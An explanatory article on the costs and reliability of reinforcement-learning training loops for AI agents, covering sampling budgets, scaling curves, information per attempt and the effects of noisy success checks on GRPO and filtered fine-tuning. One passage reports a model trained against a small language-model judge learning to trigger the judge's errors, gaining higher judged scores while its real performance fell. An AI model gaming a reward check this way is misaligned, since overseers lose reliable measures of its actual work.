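Doubling the task length from 50 steps to 100 means running 26 times as many steps, on average, for each success. Small improvements in the per-step success rate s are therefore valuable. Raising s from 95% to 99% would raise the success rate on the 100-step task from 0.6% to 37%.

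Real agents can often recover from a mistake, for example by rerunning a test and undoing a bad edit. If an agent recovers from half of its mistakes, s is in effect 97.5%, and it completes the 50-step task 28% of the time instead of 8%. Mistakes also aren't independent, since whether an agent reads the bug report correctly can determine whether it gets most of the later steps right. The formula is a good guide to how quickly costs can grow, but making a few dozen attempts and counting the successes is a better way to find the cost of a particular kind of task.

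Splitting a task can greatly reduce the number of steps an agent needs to complete it. If a program can confirm that the first 25 steps of a 50-step task went well, and the developer can save the environment at that point, the agent can retry each half separately. Finishing the task then takes about 180 steps on average instead of 650. But many tasks have no halfway state that a program can check.

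### Dividing a sampling budget

Methods such as GRPO sample new attempts for every update to the model's weights. The total number of attempts, C, is therefore a product of three choices:

C = problems per batch × attempts per problem × updates.

With a million attempts in total and 32 problems per batch, a developer can make 3,906 updates at eight attempts per problem but only 61 at 512 attempts per problem.

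In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the best division in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, mostly with GRPO. Their main experiments used 6,000 easy problems, which the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and 5,000 hard ones, which it solved at most once in 16 attempts. They varied the problems per batch from 32 to 1,024 and the attempts per problem from 8 to 2,048, as far as their hardware allowed. For each number of attempts per problem, they fitted a curve of success on unseen problems against the total number of attempts. At each budget, they took the number of attempts per problem with the highest curve as the best choice.

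With few attempts per problem, the model improved quickly and then stalled. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts on easy problems rose to 512, and even 2,048 brought no further gain. On hard problems, the best number levelled off sooner, and 512 attempts gave worse final results than fewer attempts did.

Hard problems need fewer attempts, even though successes on them are rarer. If the success rate is 1%, eight attempts produce at least one success 8% of the time, and 64 attempts do so 47% of the time. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use too much of the budget on problems the model still can't solve. Smaller groups allow more updates, which help on problems where the model already has some successes.

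The best number of attempts also depends on what the developer wants to improve. On easy problems, extra attempts mainly helped the model solve the same problem four times out of four, while on hard problems they mainly helped it solve a problem at least once in four tries. The second improvement is more useful if the agent can retry.

Another reason to make many attempts per problem is that training on one problem can undo progress on another. Even in the easy set, the model ended up almost never solving some problems it had originally solved at least 30% of the time. Progress was more uniform with 128 attempts per problem than with eight, for the same total number of attempts.

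The number of problems per batch mattered less than the number of attempts per problem. On easy problems, changing the batch size moved the score on unseen problems by 1.9%, while changing the attempts per problem moved it by 9.2%. On hard problems, the figures were 2.2% and 3.1%. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the attempts per problem first, then using the smallest batch that keeps training stable and using the remaining compute for updates. The best number of attempts per problem is lower when the problem set is small. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, it fell from 512 to 256, and more attempts than that led to overfitting.

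These experiments used mathematics questions with a single answer and budgets of millions of attempts. A developer with a budget of only 8,000 software repair attempts is probably at the low end of these curves, where small groups did best. The three-way division also doesn't apply to a single round of filtered fine-tuning, in which the developer can make any number of updates from one batch of samples.

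### More attempts or more variety

So far the set of problems has been fixed, but the developer could also spend the money on new tasks or environments. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared these options for agents built on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task separately. They defined the loss L as −log(success rate) and fitted

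L = K × D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the number being varied, K is a constant and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. A higher α means that increasing D removes the rest of the loss faster. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems using Python.

| What increases | α | Reducible loss removed by doubling it | Removed by a tenfold increase |
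|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 61% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 45% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% | 22% |

In experiments by He and colleagues, a new environment could be a different project or website, or an existing one with different tools or a different success check. New projects helped most, and the three kinds of change ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and kind of task. Spreading 64 software environments over eight projects instead of one raised success on unseen projects from 18.0% to 26.1%.

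New environments also cost more. He and colleagues put the price at about $4.10 for a synthetic environment, $0.18 for a task and $0.02 for an attempt. At those prices, new tasks are usually a better buy than variants of an existing environment, and a new project is better still if it costs less than roughly $40. Additional attempts came last in every case. A real code project with working tests can easily cost more than $40. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours preparing 11 of them, or 18 hours each. For a small team, new tasks in existing projects may therefore be the best buy.

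A 14-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 51.3% when the budget was divided according to these results, and 42.9% when nearly all of it went to attempts. At small budgets, the choice made almost no difference. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after training 849 models. As the data budget grew, adding more varied tools and databases became more effective than adding more tasks.

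### How the gains level off

Whatever the developer buys, each additional dollar eventually achieves less. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mainly on mathematics. They found that the success rate R after an amount of training compute C follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

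R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. For the paper's best method, B was about 2, so the model makes 80% of its gain by twice C_mid, 94% by four times C_mid and 98% by eight times.

A developer can use this formula to predict the results of a long run from a shorter one. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fit less stable.

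The formula also separates changes that raise the ceiling from those that only help the model reach it sooner. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised it too. The way rewards are scaled had little effect on the ceiling or on how quickly the model reached it. Some methods that did better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a short comparison can favor the wrong method. Training a bigger model can also be a better use of compute than a longer run. Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 experts and uses 17 billion parameters for each token, needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to outperform the 8-billion-parameter model.

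A curve that fits the data well may still forecast poorly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a formula in which each doubling of compute raises performance by the same amount. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, although only the S-shaped curve levels off. Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning. If a developer's results have not begun to level off, early gains are little help in estimating the ceiling. Settings from a small run may also not suit a large one, since *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all change with compute.

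Khatri and colleagues measured success on unseen problems of the same kind as the training problems, with a fixed model and training set. They left the study of multi-turn agents to future work.

### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that training on pass/fail results is inefficient for a more basic reason. He set out the argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). However long an attempt is, its result can only be a pass or a fail, which carries at most one bit of information. If the success rate is p, the average is

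p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

That is one bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The first term is the information from successes, discussed earlier under task difficulty. The second is the information from failures, which filtered fine-tuning discards.

Ord compared this with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict each token of existing text. He estimated that a token provides about three bits for most of pre-training. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before learning whether its answer was right, and he guessed that it would write a million for tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Pre-training would then provide about 30,000 times as much information per token as the 10,000-token attempts and three million times as much as the million-token attempts.

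Ord noted that these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn. He also noted that a score for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that knowing whether a task succeeded may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also from October 2025, tried to estimate the practical effect from charts that OpenAI published. Two of them plotted the accuracy of its o1 model on AIME, the mathematics competition, one against training compute and the other against the compute used to answer each question. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that each covered roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more compute for answering raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the training line was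 half as steep, he inferred that going from 20% to 80% would take 100² = 10,000 times as much training compute. A later chart for o1 and o3 was roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

He then used earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much compute for answering improves a model about as much as 100 times as much compute for pre-training, which was roughly the increase from one GPT model to the next up to GPT-4. By the same squaring rule, reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much compute for the same gain.

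In Ord's view, the early gains took little extra compute only because reinforcement learning had started as a tiny share of the total. If it grows from 1% of the pre-training compute to 10%, the total rises by only about 9%. Once it matches the pre-training compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. He concluded that the period of gains for little extra compute was nearly over. For a small developer who starts from someone else's finished model, reinforcement learning is still a small share of the combined compute, so increasing it adds little to the total.

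### Replies to Ord

One bit of information can affect many decisions. The agent in the earlier example succeeds 40% of the time if it reproduces the bug first and 10% if it edits straight away. If a developer knows these two rates but not which approach has which, a single result provides only about 0.09 bits towards the answer. After ten attempts with each approach, the odds in favor of the right answer are typically about 200 to 1. The same 20 results also provide evidence about the agent's other habits, and a good habit can help with thousands of other bugs.

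This is consistent with the one-bit limit, since 20 results still carry at most 20 bits, but it shows that a small amount of information can be enough if it concerns the right choices. However, a successful attempt may contain a hundred decisions, some useless or harmful, and training reinforces all of them. It can take many attempts for these errors to average out.

The evidence from OpenAI's charts is less certain. Ord supported his estimate by comparing o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5, but OpenAI may have changed other things between those models, including the base model and the rest of the training. The chart of o1's training avoids this problem, but it covers only one mathematics test. Answers also tend to get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. In that case, 100 times the compute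 allows only ten times as many attempts, which alone could explain a line half as steep.

Khatri and colleagues found that better methods raised the ceiling considerably, which is another reason not to treat these figures as fixed. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, but their developers publish too little to show how much of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning.

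A different reply is that expensive attempts can be an investment. If a model needs a long search to answer a question, its owner pays for a similar search every time someone asks, but can also train the next model on the answer. In a January 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that whenever o1 reaches a correct answer, its developer can remove the dead ends and use the cleaned-up solution to train a later model such as o3.

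The possible savings are large. Pan and colleagues' agent solved 20.6% of its tasks with one attempt and 32.0% when a judge picked the best of 16 attempts. At $1 per attempt, ignoring the cost of the judge, a solved task costs $4.85 with one attempt and $50 with 16. An agent that could reach 32.0% in one attempt would solve a task for $3.13. Training doesn't always achieve this, and self-training made Pan and colleagues' agent worse in the same scaffold.

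Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that models could keep producing better training data by thinking for longer. It expects this to become harder once the data has to be better than anything human experts can provide, because there will be no existing work of that quality to draw on.

### When the loop pays for itself

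For a developer with a particular job to do, the main question is how much work the improved agent will get. Suppose an attempt costs $1, checking is free and the loop raises the success rate from 20% to 40%. Before training, one attempt at each of 100 tasks solves 20 of them, at $5 each. Afterwards, the same $100 solves 40, at $2.50 each. If the loop cost $9,000, it pays for itself after

$9,000 / ($5 − $2.50) = 3,600 solved tasks.

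The $9,000 could be $8,000 for eight attempts at each of 1,000 training tasks, plus $1,000 for training and testing. In the next table, the cost stays at $9,000 and the success rates vary.

| Success rate before and after | Saving per solved task | Solved tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | $25.00 | 360 |
| 20% to 40% | $2.50 | 3,600 |
| 20% to 30% | $1.67 | 5,400 |
| 20% to 22% | $0.45 | 19,800 |
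| 60% to 63% | $0.08 | 113,400 |

A small gain takes a long time to recover the cost of training, especially when the agent is already good. Self-training has worked poorly for agents that rarely succeed, even though an increase from 2% to 4% would seem to be good value. At 2%, the 8,000 training attempts would produce only about 160 successes. Small gains are also expensive to confirm. Slinko and colleagues ran each evaluation seven times on 500 tasks, which would cost another $3,500 here.

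If checking costs money, the loop may pay off much sooner. Suppose a person has to review every attempt in everyday use, at $10 each. A solved task then costs $55 before training and $27.50 afterwards. If automatic tests can still check the training attempts for free, the $9,000 loop breaks even after 328 solved tasks. If a person has to review the training attempts too, the loop costs $89,000 and breaks even after 3,237 solved tasks. The loop therefore pays off best when the agent can train on tasks that are cheap to check and then do similar work that is expensive to check.

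The calculation so far counts only the money saved on each solved task. Solving more tasks can also be valuable. If each solved task is worth $10 and the agent has one attempt per task, raising the success rate from 20% to 40% adds $2 of value per attempt, and the loop pays for itself after 4,500 attempts.

Reusing attempts lowers the cost further. If the agent made them while doing paid work, and the developer has permission to train on them, the only remaining cost is $1,000 for training and testing. At a saving of $2.50 per solved task, the developer recovers that after 400 solved tasks. If four models share the $8,000 cost of sampling, each costs $3,000 and needs 1,200 solved tasks to recover it, provided they all gain as much from the training. Later models may gain less or get worse, as Wu and colleagues found when they trained a newer model on old public trajectories.

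The developer also has to recover the cost before the agent becomes outdated. At 100 solved tasks a day, 3,600 tasks take 36 days. If a better base model comes out before then, the developer may want to switch and train again, although the tasks and success checks will still be useful.

Later rounds need separate calculations because their gains are usually smaller. If a second $9,000 round raises the success rate from 40% to 46%, it saves about $0.33 per solved task and recovers its cost after 27,600 solved tasks, nearly eight times as many as the first round.

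## When the success check makes random mistakes

Even a success check that is right 95% of the time can produce a training set made up largely of failed attempts. On hard tasks, failures far outnumber successes, so the small share of failures that pass by mistake can be as numerous as the real successes.

Let TPR be the true positive rate (the share of successful attempts that the check passes) and FPR the false positive rate. If the agent's success rate is p, a fraction p × TPR of its attempts succeed and pass, and a fraction (1 − p) × FPR fail and pass anyway. The share of kept trajectories that are true successes is therefore

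p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

The table gives the results of 10,000 attempts when TPR is 95% and FPR is 5%.

| Success rate | True successes kept | Failures kept | Share of kept that truly succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

On hard tasks, passing fewer failures helps much more than passing more successes. If 1% of attempts succeed, raising the TPR to 100% would raise the share of true successes among the attempts that pass only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the FPR to 1% would raise it to 49%.

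An average over all tasks can hide the problem. In the earlier example of eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, suppose the check has these error rates.

| Success rate | Tasks | Kept, no cap | False successes among them | Kept, at most two per task | False successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 2,064 | 12 | 600 | 3 |
| 50% | 300 | 1,200 | 60 | 588 | 29 |
| 10% | 200 | 224 | 72 | 202 | 65 |
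| 1% | 200 | 94 | 79 | 92 | 78 |
| All | 1,000 | 3,582 | 223 (6%) | 1,483 | 175 (12%) |

Capping the number of trajectories per task stops easy tasks from dominating the data, but here it also doubles the share of false successes. Training rules that favor rare successes also increase the influence of false ones. Budianu and Bejar point this out in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* for the method that divides each reward by the group's average. If K of N attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of (N − K)/K. With eight attempts, a lone pass gets a weight of 7, while each of six passes gets 0.33. A false success that is the only pass on a hard task therefore gets the largest possible weight.

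### From one round to the next

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Filtering multiplies the successes by TPR and the failures by FPR, so

odds among kept trajectories = odds among all attempts × TPR/FPR.

With the rates above, TPR/FPR is 19. Suppose that each round of training makes the agent's success rate equal to the share of successes among the attempts the check kept, and that the check makes new random errors each round. An agent that starts with a success rate of 1% then reaches 16% after one round, 78% after two and 99% after three. Most of the first training set is wrong, but it contains a higher proportion of successes than the agent's original attempts, so the next round starts from a higher success rate. Progress is slower with a weaker check, such as the model judge described earlier. It passed 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of incorrect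 ones, a ratio of only 2.5, and five rounds would take the agent from 1% to 49%.

Real training is much less effective than this. Patel and colleagues' web agent succeeded on 7.1% of its tasks, and 43% of the trajectories its filter kept were true successes. A model that reproduced this mix on every task would have succeeded 43% of the time, but the trained agent reached 8.9%. One reason is that the odds calculation applies to one task at a time, while successes pooled from many tasks come mostly from the easier ones. Another is that fine-tuning on a few dozen trajectories can't make an agent match their success rate on tasks where it had no successes.

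The assumption that the check errs independently on each attempt matters just as much. Suppose instead that 5% of the agent's failures are of a kind that always passes, such as a patch that breaks a case no test covers, and 5% of its successes are of a kind that never passes. The error rates are the same as before, so the first round still raises the agent's success rate from 1% to 16%. But everything the agent now produces always passes, so the filter removes nothing in the second round and the success rate stays at 16%.

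Some evidence suggests that checking errors cluster among answers to the same question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model gave to mathematics questions. The correlation between checking errors in the same group was 0.53, so eight answers gave only as much information about the error rate as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Errors clustered strongly for answers containing square roots or intervals and hardly at all for answers with units. Part of the correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others, an effect Xin did not separate out. Either way, several kept answers to one question give less reassurance than they would if their errors were independent.

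### Youden's index

Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so its response to errors depends on more than the quality of the kept set. For a single task, an attempt passes the check with probability

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + J × p, where J = TPR − FPR.

J is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for one that passes failures as often as successes, and negative for one that passes failures more often. Since TPR and FPR are fixed, ∇q = J∇p. So if J is positive, training on the faulty check pushes the model in the same average direction as training on a perfect one, but more weakly.

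J is positive exactly when TPR/FPR is above 1, so J and the odds calculation give the same direction of learning, but they can give very different speeds. For example, J is 0.3 both for a check that passes 30% of successes and no failures and for one that passes every success and 70% of failures. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, all the trajectories the stricter check keeps are true successes, compared with 14% of those the lenient check keeps. The stricter check is far better for filtered fine-tuning, although it needs more attempts.

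Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for GRPO. The check passes successes more often than failures by J, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), so the average scores of successes and failures differ by J/σ. This gap pushes up the log-odds of success at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), because a group teaches little when nearly all its attempts have the same outcome. Converting log-odds back into a probability adds another factor of p(1 − p). In the simplest case, with one right approach and one wrong one, the success rate changes at the rate

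dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive. If J is above zero, the success rate rises towards 100%. If J is zero, the success rate has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. With several right and wrong approaches, the equation gains another positive factor, which changes the speed but not the direction. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, random errors delay the result without changing it.

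The delay can be long on hard tasks. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, J is 0.9, and the equation gives a learning speed of 90% of the error-free speed when the agent succeeds half the time. The speed falls to 78% at a success rate of 10% and to 38% at a success rate of 1%. This happens because GRPO divides by the variation in rewards, which false positives increase without adding information about which attempts succeeded.

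### Testing the prediction on code

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, with the model making eight attempts at each. They checked each attempt with unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random, independently for each attempt. They used no penalty for moving away from the original model. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps per run. The table shows the share of 594 unseen problems that the model solved on its first try, based on the unflipped test results.

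| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The model collapsed surprisingly quickly even when J was only slightly negative. Rad and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the model wrote more answers over the length limit as it got worse, and those answers automatically received no reward.

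These runs can't show that noise leaves the final result unchanged, because every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that the curves are consistent with their prediction.

The two settings with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their theory's prediction that errors shrink faster without false negatives once the model is nearly always right, but that would make false negatives more harmful at that stage. The equation does fit the result at the start of training, when the model's success rate is about 13%. There it gives a learning speed 2.3 times as high with only false negatives as with only false positives, because σ is much smaller.

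### How much noise training tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used a stronger model and an easier set of problems. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, with three tests and 16 attempts per problem. The reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, a flip reversed every test result for all 16 attempts at once, and they drew new flips each time a problem came up. The table gives the average percentage reward on 90 unseen problems over two evaluations late in training. The untrained model scored 48.7%.

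| Groups flipped | Late reward | Difference from no flips | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | | |
| 5% | 88.2 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 88.4 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 88.4 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 87.0 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 80.6 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

At 50% noise, the average was 35.5, and results varied enormously between runs. The losses at up to 20% noise look negligible, but the intervals include losses of three or four points, and they cover only variation between training runs, not variation from the choice of the 90 problems. The paper's revised version is therefore more cautious than its title and doesn't claim a general level of noise that training can tolerate.

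Flipping a whole group is also an unusually mild error for GRPO. It reverses every attempt's score relative to the group average, so if a fraction f of groups are flipped, the training signal is on average 1 − 2f times its normal strength. At 20%, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and its direction is still correct. If all 16 attempts fail, a flip marks them all as passes, but their scores remain equal, so the model learns nothing from them. If errors affected attempts separately, a few of those failures would pass and the model would learn to imitate them. In filtered fine-tuning, by contrast, flipping a whole failed group would add 16 failures to the training data.

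Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of flip, each with a probability of 10%. These are rewards at the last evaluation.

| What one flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All tests, for all 16 attempts | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test, for all 16 attempts | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All tests, for one attempt | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| One test, for one attempt | 85.2 | 86.4 |

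Errors in individual attempts reduced performance by about two to five points, which is more than errors shared by a group did. The exact differences are uncertain because most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the results fit the argument about failed groups.

Part of the tolerance may have come from the formatting penalty, which the noise did not affect. An answer without a properly marked block of code always received −0.25, so the model could learn to finish its answers in the right format however unreliable the tests were. With 50% of results flipped, the best score in each run still averaged 59.9, well above the untrained model's score.

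In a more realistic experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached a best score of 87.1, compared with 90.0 for training on real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 70.4 and then declined to 65.2, even as the judge gave it higher and higher scores. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one was more often wrong when it predicted a pass. There was only one run per judge, and each judge graded a different model's answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The decline seems to come from errors that the agent can learn to trigger, which random flips can't reproduce.

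Noise also had little effect in a small test on graduate-level science questions. Qwen3 8B improved from 54.0% to 60.0% without noise and to 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped, though each figure comes from a single run.

### When random errors lower the final result

Other studies found larger losses from random errors. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, flipped the rewards of individual answers while training small models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The corrected columns below show the effect of a method for offsetting the errors.

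| Model and problems | No errors | FPR 10%, FNR 20% | Corrected | FPR 30%, FNR 40% | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.6% | 53.0% |

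FNR is the false negative rate. J is 0.7 in the milder setting and 0.3 in the harsher one. The harsher errors lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 27 points but barely lowered Llama-3.2-3B's, so J alone is a poor predictor of the size of the loss.

One reason for the losses is a limited training budget. If errors halve the speed of learning and the developer doesn't train for longer, the model finishes at a lower point on the same learning curve.

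Regularization can make the loss permanent. Many developers add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original version, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The model stops improving where the pull of this penalty balances the push from the rewards. Errors weaken the push but not the pull, so they move the stopping point. For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis puts it where

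log-odds of success = original log-odds + J/(βσ),

and β is the strength of the penalty. Take a task with an original success rate of 10% and set β to 1. With a perfect check, training settles at a success rate of 45%. If both error rates are 5%, it settles at 41%, and if both are 30%, at 20%. Training for longer doesn't help. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add a penalty to their own equation, so the two theories don't conflict.

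Clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the model, can also affect the results. El Mansouri and colleagues did not use it in their main runs, and Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about six points. They also describe a study in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped and 75.9% with none, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The theory predicted only slow progress in that case, because J was 0.4.

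*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation can make up for a less accurate check. It added false positives and false negatives when training two small Qwen models on GSM8K, then increased the number of attempts per question. The gap in accuracy persisted even with substantially more attempts, which is evidence against using larger groups of attempts to compensate for noise. This is a less direct test of "rate, not fate", which concerns longer training, because larger groups reduce the random variation in each update but leave J unchanged.

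The errors that real checks make can do less harm than errors injected on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhang used Python tests that missed some bugs. The incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on unseen problems by only 0.2, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. In another study they describe, correcting a mathematics checker's natural false negatives raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

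### Wrong answers that the model already believes

Even with random flips, the check is more likely to pass a successful attempt than a failed one on every question, as long as J is positive. A wrong answer key is different because it causes the same mistake on every attempt at that question.

Earlier work had reported that models learned mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined one such dataset, whose supposedly wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a sample of 20, eight were right, because some problems had several valid answers and some answers matched the key in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a checking program and manual review to remove the correct answers, which made up 16.4% of the data. This left 12,769 wrong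 answers.

Training the same model on these gave accuracy 9 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems than training on correct answers. The model did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

Calculating Youden's index separately for each question helps to explain the damage. When the key is wrong, a correct answer never passes, so TPR is zero. If half of the model's mistakes on that question match the key, FPR is 50% and J is −0.5. Training then pushes the model away from the right answer on that question, even if the dataset's average J is well above zero. Because the wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, the model often matched them, and its average reward in training was 149%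 higher than with correct keys.

The model trained on wrong answers beat the untrained model on a single attempt but did up to 6.1 points worse when both had several attempts. But in Plesner and colleagues' experiment with 40% of groups flipped, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, while the chance of solving it in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4%. Random errors seem to have made that model less consistent, whereas training on wrong answers strengthened particular mistakes at the expense of other answers.

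### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the check's error rates, there is a simple way to remove their average effect. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, with

(r − FPR) / J.

With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, a passed check scores 1.056 and a failed check scores −0.056. A true success then scores 0.95 × 1.056 − 0.05 × 0.056 = 1 on average, and a true failure scores 0 on average, the same as under a perfect check.

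When training subtracts the group average, FPR cancels out of the corrected score and leaves the ordinary score divided by J. If the developer uses the same error rates for every task, the correction therefore only makes every push from the rewards 1/J times as strong. That can restore the balance with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, but it can't identify the attempts that the check marked wrongly. A stronger push may also have suited Llama-3.2-1B, which could explain why it scored 71.0% with the correction, above the 65.7% it reached when the check made no errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularization.

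Standard GRPO cancels even this effect, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grows by the same factor. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this by estimating what the standard deviation would be without errors.

Correcting for a checker's mistakes requires an estimate of its error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the GSM8K training questions, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers, and measured how a model judge graded both the altered and unaltered answers. One judge passed 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 52.5% to 59.2% and Qwen3-0.6B's from 70.9% to 73.2%. For code, where a different judge passed 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. Altered answers may be easier or harder to detect than an agent's own mistakes, so error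 rates measured this way could be quite inaccurate.

Gupta and Joshi describe Cai and colleagues' version of the correction, which needs only the false negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimated this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. With real checkers, training with this version scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than training with the uncorrected reward.

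Zhu and Kang tested that correction on data in which half of the answer keys were wrong, and supplied the true error rates. Neither it nor four other modified versions of GRPO helped consistently, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct answers. A single correction for the whole dataset can't work here because J is positive on some questions and negative on others, and strengthening every update doesn't reverse the ones that go in the wrong direction.

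Filtered fine-tuning can use known error rates in a different way. Rearranging the earlier formula for q gives

p = (q − FPR) / J,

so if 6% of attempts at a group of similar tasks pass a check with these rates, the true success rate is only about 1%, and most of the passes are false. The developer can leave those tasks out or pay for a better check on them. A single task rarely has enough attempts for this. Even if the agent can't do a task at all, eight attempts will include at least one false pass 34% of the time.

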